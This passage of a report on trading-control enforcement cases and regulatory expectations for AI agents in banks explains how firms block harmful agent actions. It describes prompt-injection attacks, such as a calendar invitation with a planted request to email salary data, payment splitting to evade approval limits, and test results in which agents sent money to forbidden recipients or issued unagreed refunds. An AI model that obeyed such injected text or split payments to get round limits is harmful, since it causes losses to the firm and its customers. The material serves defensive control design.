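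This kind of count leaves out missing controls. If the auditors had added London's missing basket block as a twentieth control and failed it, the rating would have fallen only to 75%. The Prudential Regulation Authority does not name the 19 controls or the four that were badly designed, so the auditors may have criticised the basket limits. Whatever they recommended, London still had no hard basket block in 2022.

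Even a rating weighted by value could be misleading. Blocks, rejections and suspensions held back about 94% of the erroneous basket by value, but the rest was large enough to cause the incident.

The finding that all 19 controls operated effectively is also weaker than it sounds, because a soft block can operate as designed by showing a warning and letting the trader continue. In August 2020 Citigroup's auditors reported that managers in the European cash equities business did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, including in the order system later used for the $444 billion basket. A test that confirmed only that warnings appeared would have missed this lack of monitoring.

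In November 2020 the auditors returned to Delta One and tested 31 controls, eight of them preventative. They rated 61% of the 31 effective. The controls may have got worse since 2018, but comparing the two percentages can't establish this because the auditors tested a larger set in 2020.

A good audit result can also go out of date. Another audit that month, of the electronic execution business, found that automated pre-trade checks were well designed and working. In January 2021 technicians switched off a check in Citigroup's order router because another system already performed it. A software bug also switched off three other controls, including the one against duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the router generated more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange spotted the problem, which Citigroup's monitoring staff had missed because the disabled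 control sent no notifications. Anyone who looked only at alerts during those four months could not have told whether the duplicate-order control was off or there were no duplicate orders.

The Prudential Regulation Authority also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time without following trades across them. In the 2022 incident, the selling algorithm worked as the firm expected, dividing and selling an order that it should never have received. A test of the algorithm alone would not have found that an upstream block on the basket was missing.

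### Limits that are too high or that staff can change

Merrill Lynch had hard blocks on all its order flow. According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary of the SEC's order, the broker checked orders for size, value, price and duplication, but senior managers had set many of the limits too high for the checks to be effective. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a limit of 5 million shares per order, or about 63 days of normal trading, for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day.

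The SEC found that Merrill had disrupted markets at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in less than two seconds. Merrill limited most orders from its institutional share business to between 5 million and 25 million shares, far above the size of the Qualys order. After the SEC began its investigation, Merrill cut some of its 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares, which would have stopped the Qualys order if the lower limit had applied to it.

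SEC Actions reports that Merrill's periodic reviews found the controls "functioning as expected" without considering whether the thresholds were effective. If a reviewer had submitted a test order for 30 million shares, the control would have blocked it, and the reviewer could truthfully have recorded a pass. A negative test is useful only if the forbidden action resembles an error or abuse that could plausibly happen. The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million, then its largest penalty under the rule, and found that the firm had also violated the requirement for annual chief executive certificates in 2013 and 2014.

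Citigroup also had limits that were too loose. Three days after the 2022 incident, it cut its limit on each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets more volatile, and did not review it again until after the incident. The FCA treated the missing review as a failure of due skill, care and diligence. A firm therefore needs evidence that it has rechecked its limits, even those that were reasonable when it set them.

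The firm also has to know who can change a limit. Citigroup had a system that quoted prices to clients and was meant to block activity above a maximum-value limit, but its equity derivatives traders could change the limit themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes, 31 of which were increases. They did so without the required approval from a risk and compliance council, which they did not know they needed.

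In the 2025 London Metal Exchange case, staff switched off a control altogether. The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million because its systems and controls were inadequate for severe market stress. On 8 March 2022, the price of its main nickel contract rose above $100,000, more than double the previous day's close, mostly in little more than an hour. The exchange suspended nickel trading for eight days and cancelled all of that day's nickel trades.

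The exchange had price bands that should have slowed the rise. The trade publication FOW (2025) quotes the FCA's finding that only relatively junior trading operations staff were on duty in the early hours. They did not escalate the price rises to senior managers, and they disabled the bands during the most extreme volatility. A trader could not have overridden the bands, but exchange staff could, so the evidence for a hard block has to cover everyone who can disable it as well as the people it restricts.

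According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the FCA did not need to decide whether the price bands would have been sufficient if staff had left them working. The exchange could therefore be at fault for how it ran the bands even though nobody had established that they would have prevented the disorder. The LME later introduced a daily price limit of 15% from the previous close.

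### When the failure began

In the Knight and Citigroup cases, the regulators found failures that began well before the incidents. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, the day the market access rule first applied, more than a year before the losses. The Prudential Regulation Authority found breaches at Citigroup from April 2018 to May 2022, and told firms not to wait for risks to materialise before acting.

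In calculating its fine, the FCA went back further, to May 2013, when New York got its basket block. It started with the £480.8 million of revenue that the relevant Delta One desks had earned since then. It took 15% of this for the seriousness of the breach, reduced the result by 45%, mainly for mitigating factors such as Citigroup's repairs and cooperation, and then applied the settlement discount. In the FCA's view, the absence of key preventive controls created a risk that "could have crystallised at any point", and it did not treat nine years without a comparable disaster as evidence that London could do without the block.

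The New York block also made it hard for Citigroup to argue that such a control was impractical or unfamiliar. Similarly, some other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, and one trading group automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their loss limits. A firm that asks an examiner to accept a weaker control in one department should expect to explain why it uses a stronger one elsewhere.

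### Five recurring faults

Most of the control failures in these cases come from the same five faults. For each fault, the last column shows evidence that can look reassuring even when the fault is present.

| Fault | Examples | Evidence that could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| The control is absent | No basket hard block at Citigroup in London; no check on orders leaving Knight's router | A high pass rate for the controls that do exist |
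| The limit is too loose | Merrill's 5-million-share limit; Citigroup's $2 billion limit for each stock | A refused test order that is larger than any likely mistake |
| People can easily override it | One button for hundreds of soft warnings at Citigroup; price bands that metal exchange staff could disable | Records that the warning appeared or that the control was installed |
| It is not connected to the action | Knight's risk monitor and its $2 million account limit | Screens and reports that staff watched throughout the day |
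| The firm tests only parts of the process | Separate system tests at Citigroup; Knight's reviews, which did not consider a router malfunction | A pass for every component tested |

Fixing the exact cause of the last incident may leave the same fault elsewhere. Knight's response to its 2011 loss from test data did not address the router that failed ten months later. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to consider whether a repair would also address similar risks in other parts of the business or group. If the insurer found that its payments agent had evaded the $10,000 approval limit by splitting an invoice, it would need to change the rule for supplier payments and check whether splitting could also evade any limits on refunds, claims and staff expenses.

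## What supervisors and compliance officers ask of firms that use AI agents

The enforcement cases rest on detailed rules for trading systems. Few regulators have written comparable rules for AI agents, and most of what they have published carries less force. Regulators can enforce a binding duty. A stated expectation describes how a regulator thinks firms should behave, and a firm that departs from it should be ready to explain why. Firms can choose whether to follow a suggestion. Vendors and consultants often blur these categories, so a compliance officer needs to know which one applies before deciding what to prove.

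### US model risk guidance leaves agents out

American bank supervisors have long given banks guidance on managing models, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, and the OCC sent it to national banks with *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

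The agencies excluded generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI because they considered both "novel and rapidly evolving". They also excluded rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a national bank used the same payments agent as the insurer, the guidance would not cover the agent, because it is agentic, or the account check, because it only compares two numbers. The guidance would cover a conventional statistical score that rated each invoice for fraud.

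The agencies give novelty as their only reason, but the old methods also fit agents poorly. Outcomes analysis, for example, compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. A payments agent takes a series of actions instead of producing an estimate, and if the account check blocks a payment, there is no later outcome to compare.

Banks must still control their agents despite the exclusion. The Federal Reserve says a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The agencies also promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but they may still act on violations of law or "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of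 model risk. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank for skipping a validation step in SR 26-2, but the promise would offer little protection to a bank that let an agent send money without any effective limit.

Some commentators doubt that the non-binding label means much. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, points out that GAO classed the 2011 guidance as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agency rules. But the Act defines "rule" broadly enough to include many policy statements, so the classification did not make the guidance enforceable against banks. The article is more persuasive when it predicts that examiners will still ask about agents on safety-and-soundness grounds.

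In April the agencies said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned in July, according to a commentary by the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, which gives examiners a framework for assessing AI and agents in lending, payments, fraud detection and other ordinary banking work. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", a term from an executive order that does not imply a bank's system is more capable than a person.

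The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to a bank's payments agent. These examples are illustrations, not OCC requirements.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example for a payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | A written statement that it may pay listed suppliers but may not edit the supplier file |
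| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | An estimate of the loss from paying a fraudster, and of how much the bank could recover |
| Control | What may prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | The account check and the agent's restricted permissions |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for it | A named manager and the reports that manager receives |
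| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures while critical work continues | A tested way to suspend the agent and pay suppliers by hand |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to operate effectively | Negative tests repeated after each software change, and internal audit's findings |

Control and Assurance correspond roughly to design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. The examiner assesses Control by looking at what could stop the $48,000 payment to the fraudster, and Assurance by looking for evidence that the same control worked both in March, when the bank updated its software, and on the day of the demonstration. The OCC puts testing, documentation, suppliers and internal audit under Assurance.

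The Control pillar also includes measures that may act too late. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two forms of human involvement. "Human-in-the-loop" generally means that a person reviews and approves an action before the system executes it. "Human-on-the-loop" means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Prior approval prevents harm if the reviewer does the job well, which regulators have reasons to doubt. Monitoring prevents harm only if the person can act before a payment becomes final, and instant payments may leave a few seconds to do so.

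Several other components bear directly on prevention:

- Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the agent is and is not designed to do, who may start it, which systems it may reach, and when a person must review or suspend it.
- The bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of its attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could gain a foothold.
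- Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. An agent that handles 5,999 of 6,000 invoices correctly is 99.98% accurate, but the bank could still lose a great deal on the other one.
- Resilience planning may cover outside agents that reach the bank through its ordinary channels, such as one that a customer uses to move money. The bank does not set that agent's instructions, so its limits have to sit in its own payment systems.

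### Tiering by consequence

A bank with a hundred uses of AI cannot test all of them equally hard, so the OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting them into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that banks classify each use by its potential consequences, how much agency they give the system and how much human oversight it has, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

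Morrison Foerster lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse an action, how sensitive the data is, how wide the agent's permissions are and which other systems depend on it. These factors can move an agent to a higher tier even if its underlying model doesn't change. If the bank switched the payments agent from overnight batches to instant payments, it would lose most of its chance to recall a mistaken payment. If it let the agent edit the supplier file, it would remove a separation of duties. Either change would justify reassessing the agent, even if its accuracy on invoices stayed the same.

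The OCC says that a bank's control intensity "could increase" with the potential consequences, and that higher-consequence uses "may warrant" tighter restrictions on autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight and more independent validation. This wording permits these measures but does not require them.

According to Newsroom America, examiners are to tailor their work to how material each use is and, for community banks, to the bank's size and complexity. The framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. A bank can use it to anticipate an examiner's questions, but there is nothing in it to comply with, so a vendor's claim that its product complies with Bulletin 2026-54 is meaningless.

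### What examiners ask in practice

Examiners began asking about AI well before the OCC published its framework. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, summarises a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. By early July the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, both in writing and in person. They asked banks:

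- what technical limits they had placed on the behaviour of their models;
- how they had organised human review;
- whether they could shut a system down in an emergency, and who had the authority to step in;
- whether they had documented backup plans;
- whether AI tools were drawing on information that nobody had authorised them to use; and
- whether suppliers, and the suppliers' own subcontractors, met comparable security standards.

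The agencies treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not mandate particular practices. The questions continued in October, when *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that three leading US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. That report also relies on unnamed sources, so it is better evidence of the subjects examiners raise than of the answers they accept.

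The questions about technical limits and unauthorised information concern prevention directly. The bank can best answer either one by having the agent attempt something forbidden and showing that the attempt is blocked. The question about emergency shutdown is different because a kill switch prevents only what the agent would have done next. If a faulty agent sent a payment every two seconds and staff took ten minutes to notice and stop it, 300 payments would go out first. A firm should therefore time its shutdown drill from the first bad action, not from when somebody presses the button.

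Limits that work without a person watching will matter more as agents run for longer. Tolomia reports that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention. Requiring a person to approve each step would remove most of the benefit.

State regulators supervise many smaller banks. A group of them has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to American Banker's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The material is also optional, but a small bank can use the document requests to see what to have ready.

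The consequences of a poor answer are less certain. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that federal regulators have recently raised the threshold for issuing and escalating criticism of banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap those policies, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks. An examiner may therefore ask repeatedly about a weak control without having grounds for a formal finding.

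### FINRA's four considerations for brokers

FINRA addresses agents in the generative AI section of its 2026 oversight report, which tells brokerage firms what its staff have observed. The section, FINRA's *GenAI*, identifies risks such as agents acting beyond the authority that the user intended, and chains of reasoning too complicated to trace or explain. It then lists four things that firms may consider:

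1. how to monitor an agent's access to systems and its handling of data;
2. where to have a "human in the loop";
3. how to track the agent's actions and decisions; and
4. how to establish guardrails that limit or restrict what the agent does.

The first and third items are about monitoring and records. The fourth is about prevention, and so is the second if the person acts before the agent does. The whole passage is permissive. Firms "may wish to consider" whether agents raise new issues, agents "may call for" special supervision, and the considerations "may include" the four items, which FINRA joins with "or". A firm that only tracked its agents would not breach this list, although tracking alone would be a poor defence after a loss.

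The duties behind the list are binding. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, and FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral. The report also suggests storing prompts and outputs and recording which version of a model a firm used and when. These records would help the firm reconstruct what an agent did and show which tests apply to which version, but they would not prevent harmful actions.

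Ruppert's follow-up post to the report describes six types of agent that brokers are using or exploring, and states that it creates no new requirements. Different rules can apply to different types. A surveillance agent that looks for insider trading is part of a detective control, so the firm mainly has to show that the agent finds what it should. A trade execution agent devises strategies and places orders. If its orders reach an exchange through a broker with market access, Rule 15c3-5 applies, and the broker needs the same proof that its controls prevent harmful orders, whether an order came from a person, a conventional algorithm or an agent.

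### Singapore, Britain, Europe and NIST

Singapore has written more specifically about agents than most countries. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the technology and media sectors, published the voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit risk at the outset by restricting an agent's tools, data access and autonomy, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions. It also recommends testing agents before deployment and monitoring them afterwards.

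The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that cover AI agents and would apply to financial institutions generally. MAS would expect institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how material each use is and apply controls throughout its life. Breaking an MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider how well a firm follows its guidelines when assessing the firm's risk.

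British financial regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and pointed to its rules on consumer outcomes and senior managers' accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to follow its principles for model risk management, which took effect in May 2024. The principles define a model more widely than the US agencies do, so it can include systems whose outputs are not numbers. The regulator also asks these banks to consider applying the principles to important rule-based methods. These banks may therefore have to consider both the payments agent and the account check, which American guidance leaves out.

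The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published a report on likely developments in agentic AI in January 2026. The report is not formal guidance, but the ICO makes clear that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal data. The binding duties come from data protection law.

Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because supervisors fear that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had expected. A recovery plan takes effect after harm has begun, so a bank cannot use it to show that its controls would have stopped an agent or an attacker. The EU AI Act will later add duties for high-risk systems.

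NIST, the US standards agency, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Its cybersecurity centre is doing related work on how a system identifies an agent, decides what the agent may do and records its actions. This matters for enforcement points because payment software cannot apply an agent's limits if the agent logs in with an employee's password. NIST's work on agents does not bind banks or brokers, but regulators and auditors often borrow from its publications. Reuters reported in December 2026 that a voluntary White House accord sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls at companies that build AI models.

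### What compliance staff want to see

Compliance officers have to use these documents to decide whether an agent may go live. Some at smaller banks are not ready to approve one. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* quotes a practitioner named Lauck, who says that these banks are "just getting their feet wet" with tools that summarise e-mails and draft documents. Lauck thinks agents might eventually move money for customers, but says the industry "has not caught up with this from a risk standpoint" and wants an independent body to accredit agents first.

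Accreditation would help a small bank that cannot examine a supplier's model itself. But the danger of an agent depends heavily on what the bank connects it to, so the bank would still need to test its own installation, including the permissions it granted and any ways to bypass the controls.

The American Banker commentary suggests that compliance staff should be ready to explain how the bank tests and monitors its agents and who provides "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve uses this term for critical analysis by objective experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to bring about change. For the payments agent, effective challenge could mean that somebody outside the team that built it tries to get a forbidden payment through, and has the authority to delay the launch if one succeeds. A report by the builders that the agent performed well would not meet the Federal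 Reserve's description.

Vendors' figures deserve more caution. *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, from the risk-management software vendor CIMCON, warns that examiners are already asking questions about AI that "72% of banks" cannot answer. That figure depends on who answered the survey, how many did and what counted as being unable to answer. Even if accurate, it would show how prepared banks are, not what regulators require of them. CIMCON recommends that banks apply the principles of inventory, monitoring, independent review, documentation and human accountability to agents now. This is sensible advice, but a bank could follow all of it and still have no control that blocks a payment before it is made.

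### Do regulators now demand proof of prevention?

Some vendors claim in their sales material that regulators now require firms to prove that their AI agents cannot take harmful actions. The table sorts the main documents and rules by how binding they are and what they cover.

| Document or rule | Force | Prevention, monitoring or both |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | Non-binding principles that exclude agents | Neither, for agents |
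| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Suggestions for examiners, with no expectations for banks | Both |
| Duty to run a US bank safely and soundly | Binding duty | Depends on the risk |
| FINRA's 2026 report and Ruppert's post | Suggestions | Both in the report; the post describes risks and uses |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding duty | Reasonably designed supervision, with the mix left to the firm |
| Rule 15c3-5, for orders sent by agents | Binding duty | Both, with automated refusal before the order |
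| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Suggestions | Both |
| MAS guidelines, as proposed in 2025 | Stated expectations | Both |
| Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles | Stated expectations | Both, with an emphasis on validation and monitoring |
| ICO report on agentic AI | Suggestions, alongside binding data protection law | Both |
| NIST's work on agents | Suggestions | Both |

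The claim is true of orders that agents send to securities markets, but the market access rule behind it dates from 2010 and applies to every kind of order. The claim is not generally true of a US bank's payments agent. None of the US documents on agents in the table requires the bank to prove that a forbidden payment will fail, and the OCC expressly declines to set such a standard. Even the market access rule requires only controls "reasonably designed" to prevent certain orders, which is less than showing that no harmful action is possible.

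Supervisors in several countries have begun to ask what limits an agent's actions, and the OCC has told its examiners to consider the controls separately from the evidence that they keep working. A bank that answers only with logs leaves the question about controls unanswered, even if no rule sets a penalty for that. When a vendor cites a regulatory demand, the compliance officer can ask for the name of the rule, the sentence that creates the duty and the kinds of firm it covers. If the vendor cites Bulletin 2026-54, the bank may still have good reasons to buy the product, but the bulletin does not create a legal obligation to do so.

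## Choosing the control and placing it before the action

A firm that wants to show it can stop harmful actions has to say which actions it means, then trace each one to the moment it takes effect. The work goes in this order:

1. List the harmful actions and decide which ones the firm must prevent and which it can afford to find later.
2. Find the last point that each action must pass before it takes effect.
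3. Put the enforcement point there and choose the kind of control.
4. Look for bypass paths.
5. Decide what happens when the control itself fails.

### Listing the harmful actions

The list should start from the agent's tools, because its instructions only describe what the firm hopes it will do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests assuming the worst case, in which prompt injection gives an attacker direct access to the agent's tools. The insurer would therefore ask what a fraudster could do with the payments agent's mailbox, supplier look-up and bank connection.

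| Harmful action | Last point it must pass | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an account that is not in the supplier file | Payment software, just before it instructs the bank | Hard block |
| Pay the same invoice twice | Payment software | Hard block on a repeated supplier and invoice number |
| Evade the approval limit by splitting an invoice | Payment software, using running totals | Hard block on the total |
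| Change a supplier's approved account | The database that holds the supplier file | Withheld permission |
| Give a payment the wrong expense category | The ledger | Monthly review |

### Turning a written norm into a rule

Company policies rarely come in a form that software can check. The insurer's policy might say "pay only genuine suppliers", but a payment request has no field for genuineness. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes five steps for getting from one to the other. The firm extracts the objective, rewrites it as a structured rule, judges whether software can enforce the rule before the action, assigns it to a type of control, and names the evidence and an owner. Koch has not tested the method in a working firm, but the second step is a good way to expose vague policies. For the account check, the structured rule could be:

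| Part of the rule | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The payments agent |
| Action | Send a payment |
| What it affects | The insurer's bank account |
| Condition | The receiving account is in the supplier file |
| Decision | Allow if the condition holds, otherwise refuse |
| Evidence | A record of the request, the rule and the decision |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable |

The rule is exact because it leaves out the hard part, which is judging whether a supplier is genuine. The clerk who adds accounts to the supplier file now makes that judgment. The insurer therefore needs evidence about how clerks approve changes to the file, as well as evidence that the software compares the numbers.

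Some norms can't be enforced this way at all. Koch's example is a procurement agent that compares suppliers and drafts purchase orders. Software can readily check that a supplier is on an approved list, or that a person has approved any purchase above €5,000, but not that the agent's ranking of suppliers is "fair". People disagree about what fairness requires, and unfairness may show up only across many rankings, so the software may find nothing to refuse in a single ranking.

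The firm could enforce a narrower rule, such as requiring the agent to compare at least three quotes, but it should then claim only that the agent did this. For fairness itself, Koch recommends careful design of the ranking method, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

A firm might ask an AI model to translate the firm's norms into rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular if the model also has to obey the rules, because someone who manipulates the model could get it to write permissive rules for itself. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using a separate model that reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions. This model writes a policy for that one task, which ordinary software then enforces. Even with the agent fully under an attacker's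 control, these policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one benchmark and 62–85% on another with longer tasks.

This is useful for a general assistant whose tasks change with every request, but it would be a poor basis for telling an examiner that forbidden payments cannot go out. The payments agent has one job, so the insurer can write its rules by hand and have somebody review them.

### When detection is enough

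Detection is enough when the firm can undo the action, will notice it in time to do so, and would lose little in the meantime. The expense categories in the insurer's list meet all three conditions. The agent handles 6,000 invoices a year, or about 500 a month. If it mislabelled every payment for a month, a clerk would need about 17 hours to correct the entries at two minutes each, but no money would have gone to the wrong place.

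Payments fail the test because one mistake can cost $48,000 and the bank may be unable to recall the money. Sending a customer's medical details to the wrong address also fails, even if the financial loss is small, because the disclosure cannot be undone.

The firm should compare how long it takes to detect a harmful action with how long it has to reverse one. If a bank can usually recall a payment only within a day of sending it, a weekly review will find most mistakes too late. The law may also require a control before the action, as the market access rule does for orders sent to US exchanges.

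Sometimes a firm relies on detection because no preventive rule is available. If a genuine supplier invoices an insurer for work that was never done, the account number will match and the payment will look normal. The insurer can then limit the damage by capping what it pays each supplier or by delaying large payments until somebody confirms the work was done.

### Finding the last point

If a check runs too early, the action it approves may differ from the one the software carries out. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented insurance application. The insurer requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the software sends the application for an automatic quote. A later document adds a $75,000 claim. The total is now $285,000, but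 the check has already run, and the applicant gets a quote without a manager's review.

Every component worked as specified. The remedy is to repeat the check on the final figure, immediately before the software commits to the quote. For a single figure, the firm could move the check to the end. If several figures become final at different stages, it has to recalculate all of them before committing.

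The enforcement point also needs information that the agent has not influenced. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an application with three or more serious exceptions must go to a senior underwriter. The application starts with four, but separate automated steps resolve a mismatched address, remove a claim as a duplicate and classify a discrepancy as immaterial. The final check correctly counts the one that remains, so it doesn't refer the application to a senior underwriter. A better check would count the exceptions in the original documents, using the policy's definitions. Similarly, the payment software should take an invoice's total from the stored invoice record, not from the agent's summary.

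Surapani and colleagues describe six places where a firm can put the check, from a filter next to the model to the service that carries out the action. A check closer to the model has more information about the task but is less able to stop an action that takes another route.

In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted request to e-mail the user's salary details to an outside address. Software that manages the whole task can detect that the request came from an invitation and not from the user. The e-mail service receives only a valid login and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside e-mail or let this message through. But if the agent bypasses the managing software, only the e-mail service can still block the message.

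A firm may therefore need checks in both places. It can also give the final check more information by requiring each request to include a reference that the service can look up. The account check needs only an account number and the supplier file, so it belongs in the payment software. To check that a payment is owed, the insurer could require the agent to attach an invoice number and have the payment software compare the supplier and amount with the stored invoice.

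### Why an instruction in the prompt is weak evidence

The simplest way to forbid an action is to add an instruction to the agent's prompt, the text that the model receives with each task. The insurer could add "never pay an account that is not in the supplier file", but prompt injection can defeat such an instruction. David C doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection, so he recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

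Surapani and colleagues say that a prompt is not an enforcement point. The model will only probably comply with it, and nobody can formally verify compliance for every possible input. A prompt also produces no record of a decision under a rule.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compared models acting alone with models whose transfers were checked by software, using a simulated bank. It replayed 4,371 messages to 14 models, taken from a public contest in which people tried to make a payment agent break its rules. In the setups that allowed payments only to named recipients, the models alone sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550. When ordinary software checked each transfer before it happened, no money went to a forbidden recipient in 69,297 trials. The software still let permitted payments through in 25,370 of those trials.

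Uchibeke's company developed the check, which is a reason for some caution, but the outcome, whether money reached a forbidden recipient, was easy to measure. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden transfers even without the check. Their clean records may depend on which attackers they faced, because all 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions behind these trials. A firm that tested only one of those five might therefore conclude too readily that the prompt was enough.

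*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a customer-support agent that may refund up to $500. When the limit existed only as guidance, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials in which it should have passed the request to someone else. When the platform enforced the limit, the agent issued no refund above $500, but in nine trials it issued a smaller refund that the customer had not agreed to. Because the platform enforced only the ceiling, a firm could not use this control to show that the agent follows its refund procedure.

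Instructions are still worth having. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's own restraint as a first filter that reduces how many forbidden requests reach the enforcement point. But the firm shouldn't present that filter as the control that stops those requests.

### The kinds of control and what each can show

With **withheld permissions**, the firm never gives the agent the ability to perform the action. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let other companies' AI agents log into customers' accounts or make transactions there, although customers can still give some providers read-only access to their data. The best evidence is a list of the agent's actual permissions and a failed attempt to go beyond them. A written policy is weaker evidence because the firm still has to enforce it. If a customer gave an agent their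 password, for example, a bank would have to recognise that the visitor was not the customer.

In its February 2026 briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA says a mechanism is not a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it, even if it stops the order temporarily. Even with a colleague's consent, traders must also be unable to get past the limit directly, by changing its settings, or indirectly, by slicing a blocked order into smaller ones. Changing a limit requires a thorough review that involves the risk management and compliance functions.

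The briefing covers only trading, but the insurer can apply its test by replacing "trader" with "agent". The insurer's $10,000 approval rule fails the test because the agent can split an invoice to stay under the limit. The account check passes if neither the agent nor the staff who run the agent can switch off the check or edit the supplier file. The insurer can show this with the configuration, its change history, and the denial records.

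**Soft blocks.** A soft block warns the requester but lets them continue. ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks to hard blocks, with lower thresholds so that the warning comes first. It also recommends that traders take an active step to override one, such as entering the order again, and that repeated warnings alert the staff who monitor trading. A soft block is evidence, at most, that somebody received a warning. It may be even weaker evidence if the requester is an AI agent, because the agent can choose to continue. The insurer should send the warning to a person and hold the payment until that person answers.

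With a rate limit, the software caps the number or value of actions in a period. A limit of ten payments an hour, each no larger than $10,000, is evidence that the agent cannot send more than $100,000 in an hour by that route, but not that any of the payments is correct.

**Delayed execution.** The software accepts the request but waits, for example for 48 hours, before carrying it out, so that somebody has time to cancel it. The firm needs evidence that people or software check the queue before the delay ends, because an unchecked delay only postpones the harm.

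When somebody shuts down the agent, requests it has already submitted may still go through. For example, if 20 payments are waiting in the bank's queue, they will stay there. A useful shutdown procedure also cancels the agent's login and any pending payments, and the evidence should show that both steps worked.

### Split payments and running totals

The insurer's British subsidiary uses the same agent and requires a manager's approval for any payment above £10,000. The agent receives an invoice for £114,000 and divides it into twelve payments of £9,500. Each is below the limit, so the software allows all twelve.

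Suppose the subsidiary adds a limit of £25,000 a day for each supplier. The first two payments total £19,000 and go out. The third would bring the total to £28,500, so the software blocks it. Kurady and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an agent makes three $90 purchases. Each is under the $100 limit per purchase, but together they exceed the $250 daily limit. The fix is to add a check on the running total. Checking individual purchases more accurately would not help, since each one is within its limit.

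The details of the running total decide whether it works:

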